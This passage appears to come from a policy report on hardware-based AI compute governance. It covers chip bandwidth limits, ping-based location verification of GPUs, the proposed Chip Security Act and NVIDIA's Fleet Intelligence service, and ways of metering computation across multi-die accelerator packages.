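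The guarantee processor also has to be on every fast path out of the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest modifying the network card, which outside companies might be able to do without the accelerator maker's involvement. In an NVL72, however, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink without using a network card. The modified card could control the data entering and leaving the rack, but controlling the links between the rack's GPUs would require changing NVLink or its switches.

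### Limiting the links instead of the chips

In October 2023, BIS asked for technical proposals on how to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers to train powerful models.

BIS's 2022 controls applied only to chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same computing power as the originals. BIS dropped the criterion in October 2023. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which showed that a moderate cut in link speed was not enough to prevent the training of a strong model.

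RAND's Fixed Set goes further by letting chips communicate at full speed within a group but giving them very little bandwidth to anything outside it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a pod of chips, each authorised in advance to connect only to the others in that pod. The chips check one another's identities with public-key cryptography before they exchange data. They would also need to detect unauthorised changes and stop working in response. One attraction is that nobody needs to see the owner's model, data or code.

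*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rates a bandwidth limit as moderately difficult to implement and possible in under a year through changes to equipment and network settings, compared with several years for flexHEG. It says that building the limit into the chip would be more reliable. Ansari considers the chip-level version speculative and notes that the necessary bandwidth restriction does not yet exist.

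These judgements are compatible because existing equipment can divide accelerators into groups. The Blackwell server in *The Serialized Bridge* did so, and UALink switches can split a pod into "virtual pods" that cannot exchange data with one another. But in both systems the operator controls the grouping and can change it. The quick version of the Fixed Set would therefore work for an owner who cooperates or accepts frequent inspection. An owner who wants to cheat could replace the network equipment, so the chips themselves would have to refuse connections outside their group.

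Repairs are another difficulty. NVIDIA designs its racks so that technicians can remove a tray while the rest of the rack keeps running. Each tray in the GB300 version of the NVL72 holds four GPUs, so an authority would have to admit four new identities to the set for each replacement tray. Otherwise, the set would shrink with every failure.

A limit on links can prevent a large training run only if three things are true:

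1. The run needs more chips than one group contains.
2. The chips must exchange so much data that slow links between groups would make the run impractical.
3. The boundary between the inside and the outside of a group stays where the rule put it.

### How many chips a large run needs

A run needs fewer GPUs when each GPU package is faster. A run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order, would need about 14,600 Hopper GPUs but only about 1,650 Rubin GPUs if it lasted 100 days and the GPUs achieved 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. The Rubin GPUs would fit in 23 NVL72 racks.

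A Fixed Set of 72 Rubin GPUs would still be an obstacle, because on the same assumptions one rack would need more than six years for the run. But if the rule allowed a whole NVLink group, and NVIDIA built groups of 1,152 accelerators, a single group with Rubin's speed would finish in about 144 days without needing to send data across the boundary. Larger runs would need proportionally more chips, so the limit would still slow frontier developers, but it would no longer stop a run of the size the executive order singled out.

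A regulator can deal with this by limiting total performance instead of the number of chips. It would also have to lower the limit as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation, a trend that Ansari counts among the main threats to governance through computing power.

### How much data the groups must exchange

In ordinary training, the accelerators combine their updates to the model after every step. Suppose that each group holds a copy of the model and that the updates amount to S bytes. If the link between groups carries B bytes per second, a step takes t seconds, and the groups combine their updates once every n steps, then

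time spent communicating ÷ time spent computing = S ÷ (B × n × t)

The updates for a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending them over a link of 1 gigabyte per second takes 2,000 seconds. If the groups combine updates after every 10-second step, they spend 200 times as long communicating as computing, and the Fixed Set works as intended.

Low-communication training methods increase n. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group train separately for hundreds of steps before combining the results. In their test with eight groups, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. With n at 500 in the example above, communication takes 40 percent as long as computing, and a developer could reduce the delay by doing some of the communication during computing.

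The original DiLoCo experiments used small models. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a related method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on GPUs spread across three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. These results show that slow links don't rule out joint training, but not how well the methods work at the frontier. Reinforcement learning probably weakens the premise further, because much of its work is generating attempts at tasks, which separate groups of chips can do with only occasional updates to the model.

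The regulator could respond by lowering the bandwidth limit, but to cancel out a 500-fold reduction in communication, it would have to cut the link in the example from 1 gigabyte to 2 megabytes per second. That is still plenty for sending text to and from users, but loading a new 2-terabyte model into the group would take more than 11 days. Much of the burden would fall on owners who only wanted to run models.

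A second reply is to add other controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that developers could evade caps on each chip's computation by distributing the work. It calls for coordinated verification across distributed systems, and possibly for central licence servers or limits on cluster size. Anyone who gives this reply for the Fixed Set accepts that the link limit isn't enough on its own, since someone would still need to know how many groups a developer controlled and what those groups were doing together. Ansari notes that automatic methods for recognising AI training become less accurate when developers divide a run among several cloud providers.

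### Where the boundary lies

An owner can't bond more dies into a finished package, so the owner can't change what a boundary around the package encloses. The maker, however, can change this with every product. For example, a limit on links between packages doesn't cover the traffic between Blackwell's two dies, which BIS's measure of interconnect bandwidth also leaves out. Wafer-scale processors can put the equivalent of a small cluster inside the boundary.

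A boundary around the NVLink group expands even faster. The group has grown from 8 GPUs in a Hopper server to 72 in a rack, and NVIDIA plans for 1,152. A rule written for "the server" or "the rack" would have allowed far more computing power with each change.

Setting the limit in total performance would keep the amount of computing in a group constant, but a single product might then have to be split into several groups. A group with the same total processing performance as 100 of NVIDIA's H200s could contain at most 11 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA or the owner would have to divide each NVL72 into at least seven groups, and the owner would lose most of the benefit of buying a rack that works as one machine. The switches may be able to divide the rack this way, but that would restrain the owner only if someone else controlled the settings.

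## What location verification locates

Officials need only a rough idea of where each chip is to catch smuggling. Under most proposals, they would estimate this from how long the chip takes to send a signed reply. To enforce a limit on a cluster, they also need to know which chips exchange data with one another, and an owner can change that by moving cables.

### Timing the reply

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based, relies on "landmarks", which are trusted servers in known places. A check has four steps:

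1. A landmark sends the device a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The device signs the nonce with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature with the public key on record for that device.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the device could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so if v is its speed and t is the round-trip time,

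distance ≤ v × t ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the device is at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. IAPS writes the bound using the one-way time, which gives the same distance (5 milliseconds × 200 kilometres per millisecond).

The check depends on the device's signature as well as the reply time, because otherwise anyone with a computer near the landmark could send a quick reply in the device's place. To get the signature, a helper near the landmark would have to forward the nonce to the real device and wait, so the reply would arrive no sooner than if the device had answered directly.

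A fast reply proves that the device is near the landmark, but a slow one proves very little, because the owner can always delay a reply to make the device seem farther away. IAPS designed its anti-smuggling scheme around this asymmetry, so regulators would only try to confirm that a chip is outside the restricted countries, not pinpoint it. They can confirm this when the reply is fast enough that the chip must be closer to the landmark than any restricted country is.

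For example, Seoul is about 600 kilometres from Qingdao in China, so a landmark in Seoul can rule out Qingdao only if the reply takes less than 6 milliseconds. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so the limit there is 1 millisecond. IAPS suggests a hard limit of this kind. If a chip's reply takes too long, regulators can't rule out that the chip is in a restricted place, but they would still need other evidence to show that anyone had smuggled it.

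Landmarks would have to be close together near the restricted countries but could be farther apart elsewhere. IAPS thinks several landmarks would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, while parts of Asia and Eastern Europe might need one per major city or subregion. It estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

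### What the network does to the bound

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS describes data that travelled 11,050 kilometres between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 kilometres apart. Congestion adds more delay. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 milliseconds, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. A round trip of 356 milliseconds shows only that the two ends are within 35,600 kilometres of each other. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a reply that slow does not rule out any location.

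The assumed speed is also open to dispute. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, so a regulator who wanted a limit that no owner could beat would have to use that speed, and the 10-millisecond reply would then allow a distance of up to 1,500 kilometres. IAPS tried this with real network delays and concluded that perhaps more than half of chips in permitted places would fail the check. A check based on the fibre speed is easier for honest owners to pass, but it assumes that nobody has arranged a faster route.

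IAPS still prefers delay-based methods to the alternatives. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, compared with roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres for delay-based methods, but it is easy to falsify and its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. IAPS expects delay-based checks to deter companies that fear being caught and to make evasion harder for a state that does not. It compares them to a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled senders get past it.

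### Why extra dies do not blur the measurement

Dies in a package sit millimetres apart, and a signal crosses from one to another in about a nanosecond or less. An extra nanosecond in the round trip adds 10 centimetres to the distance bound. The best accuracy that IAPS reports, about 10 kilometres, corresponds to a round trip of 100,000 nanoseconds. Splitting a processor into two dies, or eight, therefore makes no practical difference to the landmark's estimate of its location.

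The time the device takes to sign matters much more. If signing takes a millisecond, the bound grows by 100 kilometres, which would use up the whole allowance in the Gdansk example. A verifier can subtract only the shortest time that a genuine device could need to sign. If it subtracted more, a device that signed quickly would seem closer than it was. The speed of the circuit that holds the key may affect accuracy far more than the number of dies around it.

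### The part that holds the key

A timed reply locates the circuit that signed it. IAPS defines the "asset" to be located as a device "such as a GPU chip, graphics card, or server". The arithmetic is the same for all three, but the difference matters to an export official because a server can stay in Malaysia after someone has removed its GPUs.

Locating the key also locates the computing silicon only if four conditions hold. The key must exist in one part only, and the owner must be unable to copy it, a condition that IAPS says all such mechanisms share. That part must sign the landmark's nonce during the timed exchange, since an older signature doesn't show where the part is now. The computing silicon must be physically attached to the part with the key or unable to run without it. Finally, someone must have an accurate record of which silicon belongs with which key.

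How demanding these conditions are depends on how the maker built the machine:

| System | Where the key might be | What the reply locates | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-die GPU | On the compute die | All the GPU's computing silicon | Nothing beyond the key's secrecy and the record |
| Two-die package | On one compute die, or on a separate security die | The die with the key | Nobody separates the dies, or the others cannot run alone |
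| Rack answering through a host computer | On each GPU, or in the host | Whichever of them signed | Each GPU signs the nonce, or something ties the GPUs to the host |
| Wafer-scale system | On the wafer, or in the machine around it | The wafer or the machine | If the key is off the wafer, the wafer cannot run without it |

Verifying the location of a two-die package requires much less than attesting it. As long as the package stays intact, the second die is a few millimetres from the first, so its firmware is irrelevant.

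An owner would have little reason to take such a package apart. With a GPU like Blackwell, an owner who left the die with the key in a permitted country would lose half the computing power and have to get the other die to work by itself. Leaving behind a separate security die would sacrifice less, so the owner's decision would depend more on whether the compute dies can start without it. They could not if they received their firmware only from the security die, as secondary chiplets do from the primary one in Caliptra's procedure.

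IAPS mentions "region locking", in which a chip shuts down or loses some of its capabilities, such as link speed, if nobody can verify where it is. The number of dies matters again here, because one die can send the reply for a whole package, but the lock has to restrict every die that computes.

Racks are harder because their parts are separate products joined by cables and connectors. A host computer usually handles the network connection for its GPUs. If the host passes the landmark's nonce to a GPU and the GPU signs it, the host does not need to be trustworthy, because it can delay the message but can't produce the GPU's signature. Checking every GPU in an NVL72 this way would take only 72 short replies.

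If the host signs the nonce with its own key instead, the landmark has located only the host. Genuine reports from 72 GPUs would not locate the GPUs if the host had collected the reports before the timed exchange began. Other evidence would be needed that the GPUs were still with the host, since NVIDIA designs its racks so that technicians can remove trays.

If a wafer-scale system has its key on the wafer, one reply locates as much computing power as many GPUs contain, and the owner can't remove part of the wafer and keep using both parts as before. Signals take longer to cross a wafer than a package, but even an extra microsecond would add only 100 metres to the bound. A key elsewhere in the machine would raise the same problem as a key in a host.

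Recording what each key belongs to becomes more important as products become more different. IAPS suggests that regulators might use location checks to notice large clusters of chips in one region, which could mean that someone is training a model there. A hundred replies could come from a hundred Hoppers, each with one compute die, or from a hundred Rubins, each with two much faster dies. To convert a count of keys into computing power, the regulator would need the maker's specifications for each product.

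### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough comparison so far is an October 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Feldgoise about the findings and cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise stresses that such figures are very uncertain because investigators know only about the cases they have detected. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is another chance to divert it.

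The CSET researchers considered five kinds of method:

- physical inspections
- inspections in which the owner mails in the hardware
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, methods that infer a position from the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based checks

They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

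To compare the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. This result does not depend on one particular estimate of prices or smuggling rates, but it does depend on how the simulation models the checks, including how often smugglers could evade them. Nobody has yet run ping-based checks against determined smugglers at scale.

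CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, with inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on leads. Feldgoise says location checks would flag chips that are not where they should be and make smuggling more expensive, but how much smuggling they would deter is "unknowable".

He also says that ping-based checks have serious limitations. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports two of CSET's caveats. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, so they can't reliably distinguish between nearby data centres. They also can't show who is using a chip, so they wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting GPUs that remain in Malaysia, where the exporter said they would be.

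The accuracy limit also means that timing can't show which chips are working together. Even if each of the 72 GPUs in a rack signed its own reply, the landmark could establish only that they were all within 32 kilometres of a certain point, not that they were in the same rack or even the same building. Timing can still support a rule about which country chips are in.

### NVIDIA's location service

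NVIDIA already offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that it presents as a defence against smuggling. The service checks GPU attestations and lets owners see their GPUs by site. It is free for GPU owners, cloud tenants and other operators. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the program that runs on each host, and says the program can read the host's settings but not change them.

According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an *MIT Technology Review* report, NVIDIA confirmed that the service could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. NVIDIA later announced, on 30 November 2026, that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their products in BIS audits. The service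 had been voluntary until then and covered more than 100,000 GPUs. It apparently remains optional for other customers. NVIDIA did not give a start date and, as Voltgrid News points out, has not said what happens to companies that refuse.

The service also monitors Hopper GPUs but does not attest them, so a Hopper can appear on an owner's dashboard without the signed proof of identity that a location check depends on. This gap is significant because many of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 were probably Hoppers, as Blackwell reached customers in quantity only around the start of 2025. Hopper GPUs can sign attestation reports for confidential computing, so the limitation seems to be in the service rather than the chips.

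How Fleet Intelligence determines a location is less clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses data from the server and the delay in communications. NVIDIA's technical introduction explains how the GPU signs its measurements, but not whether the service times the GPU's response or only that of the program on the host. If the GPU signs a fresh nonce within the timed exchange, the service locates the GPU. If the service times only the host program, it locates the host, and the GPU's signature separately proves that a genuine GPU answered at some point. An auditor would need to know which one NVIDIA times before relying on the result for a rack.

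NVIDIA says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that products are still there. These visits can establish facts that timing does not, such as whether the GPUs are in the rack that their host reports.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a requirement that would apply to every maker. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, originally covered products in export classes 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS. Class 4A090 is for computers and circuit boards that contain 3A090 chips. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a product or tampered with it.

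*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered product that is exported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to use techniques that are feasible at the time and make it possible to verify reliably whether the product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern".

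The definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, as well as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main choices as facility inspections, company statements and ping-based checks. As Rehman reads the text, any one of them would be enough, and the Commerce Department would choose. She objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give an owner time to move hardware before the inspectors arrived. A company's own statement would be weaker still and seems unlikely to meet CSET's criteria.

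This breadth avoids tying the law to one technology, but it leaves unclear which unit needs its own mechanism. The March text applies to a "covered integrated circuit product". If that includes a server or a rack as well as the GPUs inside it, a maker might argue that one mechanism in the host is enough. Verification would then locate only the host. The Commerce Department could prevent this by requiring a reply from every 3A090 chip, whatever it is mounted in.

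The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so Foster's account is the only evidence of what they said. NVIDIA's announcement about neoclouds makes his account more believable. The bill's one-year deadline also seems realistic for at least some methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a later IAPS report by Avellar, describes checks that exporters and officials could put in place in about that time.

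Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside devices, which sit inside servers, often in layers of infrastructure that outsiders can't see into. It adds that a chip's location means little without context, because a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The feasibility argument is weaker, since a host can pass a nonce to the GPU inside it, and Fleet Intelligence already gathers data from more than 100,000 GPUs through their hosts. The point about context is sound, and CSET makes much the same one. It shows why BIS needs separate rules on remote access, but it would still be useful for a regulator to learn that a GPU was in China instead of Singapore.

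Other critics worry about security and privacy. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that the Act could give hackers new places to break in. It also complains that passing the Act as part of a defence bill has limited the debate. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, replies that ping-based software would reveal only a chip's approximate region, and nothing about the models or data on it. It points out that chip operators already track more sensitive information, such as power use and temperature. This reply addresses the privacy objection better than the security one, since any program that responds to outside messages needs protection, however little it reveals. The added risk would depend on the mechanism a chip maker chose.

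Supporters also argue that the current system is failing. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites a smuggling ring that dealt in $2.5 billion worth of chips and calls the Act a "measured approach". The Center for AI Safety adds that officials might approve more exports if they could check where chips went.

The Act's best chance of becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to it, and China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to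 Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed, since the leaders of both chambers had already agreed. Another of the three measures would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, which Bloomberg expected within days. The Commerce Department's one-year period could not begin until both chambers had passed the text and the president had signed it.

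## Counting computation across several dies

A location check needs to cover only one die in a two-die package, but a usage meter has to cover both, because the second die may have done half the work. How much a missing die matters depends partly on what the meter counts. The published proposals mention four quantities: arithmetic operations, chip-hours, energy, and data moved between processors.

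### What a meter could count

Existing legal thresholds are set in operations. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But chips often execute more operations than the training needs, because recalculating a result can take less memory than storing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 operations when the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration may be honest, but a meter on the chip would record the higher number, so a rule has to specify which number applies.

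Engineers track this difference with two ratios. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU), where FLOP stands for "floating-point operations", counts only the necessary work. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as

MFU = (tokens per second × operations needed per token) ÷ peak operations per second

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts everything the chip executes, including repeats, while model FLOP utilisation (MFU) leaves repeats out. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the two ratios are equal by default when a chip runs a finished model, so the gap mainly affects training.

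The number format also changes the count. A Rubin GPU trains twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so a meter that didn't adjust for the format would record twice as much work for an hour of 4-bit training as for an hour at 8 bits.

Chip-hours are much easier to count. They are the industry's standard billing unit, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking them with an electricity meter on each server. To convert them into operations, a verifier needs the chip's peak speed per second and an estimate of its utilisation:

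operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

A run on 1,650 Rubin GPUs for 100 days takes 3.96 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, that is about 10^26 operations, the executive order's threshold. The total would be 7.5 × 10^25 at 30 percent and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50 percent, so chip-hours alone don't establish whether the run crossed the threshold. The number of chip-hours also depends on what counts as a chip. Each GPU has two dies, so someone who counted dies would record 7.92 million hours, and would mistakenly double the number of operations if they multiplied those hours by the speed of the whole package.

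Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume high utilisation, so that an operator can't gain hidden capacity by running chips more efficiently than expected. But an honest, inefficient operator might then be unable to account for all the computing the verifier assumes it did. They suggest offering such operators technical help.

A meter on a package's power supply can measure the energy used by all its dies from outside the processor, using equipment the owner doesn't control. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the clock speed and the amount of data the chip has to fetch. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how tightly power readings limit the operation count on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. In the worst case, the readings alone could not rule out more hidden work than the machine could have done in total in its declared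 number format. With the strictest additional checks, which included re-running the declared work, the limit on hidden work fell to about 6 percent of the machine's capacity.

Electrical measurements may be better at identifying the kind of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds. The test used a small model on a single-die GPU, and the method needs a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. The method also doesn't count operations, so it could support a ban on training but not a limit on its size.

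The amount of data moved is the weakest measure of how much computing was done. It can show which processors worked together, but low traffic doesn't prove that a run was small, because methods such as DiLoCo need little communication.

### A job split over two dies

Suppose a job of 1.6 × 10^26 operations runs on a cluster of two-die packages, and only one die in each package has a meter. If the dies share the work equally, the meter readings add up to 0.8 × 10^26, which is below a threshold of 10^26. A verifier who knows about the second die can double that sum to get the correct total.

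Doubling the metered count gives the wrong total if the split is uneven. If the metered dies do only a quarter of the work, they record 0.4 × 10^26 operations, and the doubled figure of 0.8 × 10^26 is still below the threshold. The job takes 50 percent longer, however, because the unmetered dies do 1.2 × 10^26 operations instead of 0.8 × 10^26.

More dies make the error cheaper for the owner. If a package has n identical dies and the one with the meter does a share s of the work, then

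estimated operations ÷ true operations = n × s

With two dies, the estimate falls to 40 percent of the true figure when the metered die does 20 percent of the work, and the job takes 60 percent longer than with an even split. With eight dies, the same error occurs when the metered die does 5 percent of the work, but the job takes only about 9 percent longer if the other seven share the rest evenly.

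The verifier could assume that every unmetered die ran at full speed the whole time. This would never underestimate the work, but it would overstate how much computing honest owners did. A reliable count therefore needs a meter on every die, or one placed where it can measure the work of all of them.

AMD's energy sensors already cover whole packages. According to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), the MI250X reports one figure for its two compute dies. This figure always includes both dies' energy but doesn't show how much each used. On the MI300A, which combines CPU and GPU dies, the single figure also includes the CPU and the memory.

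Counts that software reports for each "device" need more care to interpret. *Optimizing Allreduce Operations for Modern Heterogeneous Architectures with Multiple Processes per GPU* (2025) explains that the MI300A's six compute dies can appear as one, three or six GPUs. A verifier therefore has to know the setting to tell whether a reading for "one GPU" covers six dies, two or one.

### Existing performance counters

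Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering. The cheapest adapts the performance counters that engineers already use to debug and tune programs. Ansari, citing RAND, notes that the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. A governance version would add a circuit that compares the count with the maximum set by a licence.

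Ansari considers this design the weakest against a cheating owner, because the counters are open to firmware and were not designed to resist tampering. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) likewise assume that current GPUs offer little telemetry an outsider can trust. They instead look for signs of real computation in a GPU's timing and memory behaviour, and present the result as a complement to future accountability mechanisms.

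Today's counters also interfere with the work they measure. *Chopper* (2025), which describes a tool for analysing AI training on AMD GPUs, reports collecting only two or three counters at a time. Collecting them forces the GPU to run its programs one after another instead of overlapping them. A governance meter might avoid this slowdown because it needs only a running total, not a profile of each program, but its designers would have to show that it does.

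Each die in a package can count its own operations, and firmware can add up the results. It is hard to prove that every die contributed and that the firmware reading each one was genuine. That proof depends on the package's attestation, so any gap in the attestation also makes the total less reliable.

### Security blocks spread over the silicon

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into each chip. Each block does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does it only while it has permission:

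1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random nonce and sends it to an authority, usually through the chip's owner.
2. The authority signs a licence for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, then adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation the block performs lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

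A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once each block has circuits to resist physical attacks. But even with four times as many transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use only 2 percent of the H100's transistors.

The blocks meter the chip indirectly. The authority knows how much work it has licensed, although the blocks don't report how much they have done. The licensed amount is an upper limit on use, because any allowance left when the chip powers down is lost. Converting this amount into arithmetic operations would take further effort, since a block that routes data counts messages instead.

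Blocks on one die would not restrain the others, so every compute die needs its own. Large dies have room for many blocks. Putting 10,000 on each of Rubin's two dies would use about 0.24 percent of the package's transistors. The MI325X's compute dies are much smaller, and at the H100's transistor density, 10,000 blocks would fill about 3.5 percent of one. If the blocks were limited to 0.5 percent of each die, a designer could fit about 1,400 per die, or about 11,300 on all eight.

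Petrie also calls for auditors to inspect the chip's layout and confirm that every path for computing or routing data passes through several blocks. In a package like the MI325X, they would inspect the base dies as well as the compute dies. Dies of the same design share a layout, so auditors would need one inspection per design, plus checks on a sample of finished dies to confirm that the factory followed the layout. If the dies came from several makers, each maker would have to include the blocks and open its layout to the auditors.

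This design suits multi-die packages better than attestation does in one respect, because no lead die has to attest for the others. Each block checks its own licence and treats everything outside itself as untrusted. The number of licences is also manageable. A rack of 72 Rubins with 10,000 blocks on each die would have 1.44 million blocks. At two licences per block per day, a rate Petrie uses in one calculation, the authority would sign about 33 licences per second for the rack, which an ordinary server can do easily.

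Ansari points out that the blocks are exposed across the whole chip, with no single hardened boundary around them. Petrie relies on the number of blocks for protection, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the essential circuits beside them, then repeat the work on every chip.

### A separate guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne call flexHEG's guarantee processor an "interlock" when it sits on the accelerator's data path. The interlock could be a circuit on the accelerator's die, a chiplet beside that die, part of the memory, or a separate component that relays network traffic.

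An interlock at the edge of a package can monitor all of the package's external traffic, however many dies are inside, provided that no die has an external link that bypasses it. It doesn't measure traffic between the dies, and it can't count arithmetic operations from the data alone, because a chip can do many or few operations on the same data.

Petrie and Aarne therefore assume that the interlock also keeps a local log of operations. They suggest several sources for it, including performance counters, power readings, and the kernels that the accelerator executes (the small programs that tell a GPU what to calculate). Counters have to cover every die, as before, but using kernels can avoid that problem. Multiplying two square matrices with 10,000 rows takes about 2 × 10^12 operations by the standard method, however many dies share the work. In the MI300A's default setting, the hardware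 automatically distributes each job over all six compute dies, so the kernel describes the whole job and the verifier doesn't need to know the split.

Counting computation from kernels assumes that the accelerator does what the kernels tell it to. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor check this by recalculating a random sample of results. They would like the processor to have as much computing power as one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell GPU, or about half a percent of the GPU's total. For some checks, it would also read the accelerator's memory.

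Reading memory can be harder with several dies. *Fleet* (2026) explains that each of the MI350X's eight compute dies has a private cache, a small store for recently used data. In some modes, a die's new results stay there until software writes them back, so a guarantee processor that read main memory too early might find old values. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the timing of checks needs careful design.

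### Counting across many accelerators

Petrie and Aarne want to know how many operations anywhere in a cluster could have contributed to a particular result, such as a finished model. Passing along only a running total would count some of the operations twice.

In their example, accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to accelerator B. B does 1,000 more and reports a total of 3,000 when it returns the result. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two did only 3,000 between them.

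Their solution is to keep a separate entry for each source. All the accelerators start by powering off and on to clear their memory, and each interlock gives itself a new identity number and a count of zero. Whenever it sends data, it sends its whole log first. The receiving interlock adds any sources it didn't have and, for sources it already had, keeps the higher count:

| Event | A's log | B's log |
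|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B returns the result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

A's log now totals 3,000. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a log for a million accelerators would take up about 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another.

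The method works less well between dies in a package because they exchange data in pieces of perhaps a hundred bytes, and a log of several megabytes can't precede each piece. Treating the package as one source is more practical, but its local count must then already include every die.

The count can be too high because it includes everything an accelerator has done since it powered on, including work unrelated to the result. It can also be too low. Petrie and Aarne mention that failed attempts at generating training examples use computing power but are never sent to another accelerator, so the count misses them. This could matter a good deal in reinforcement learning.

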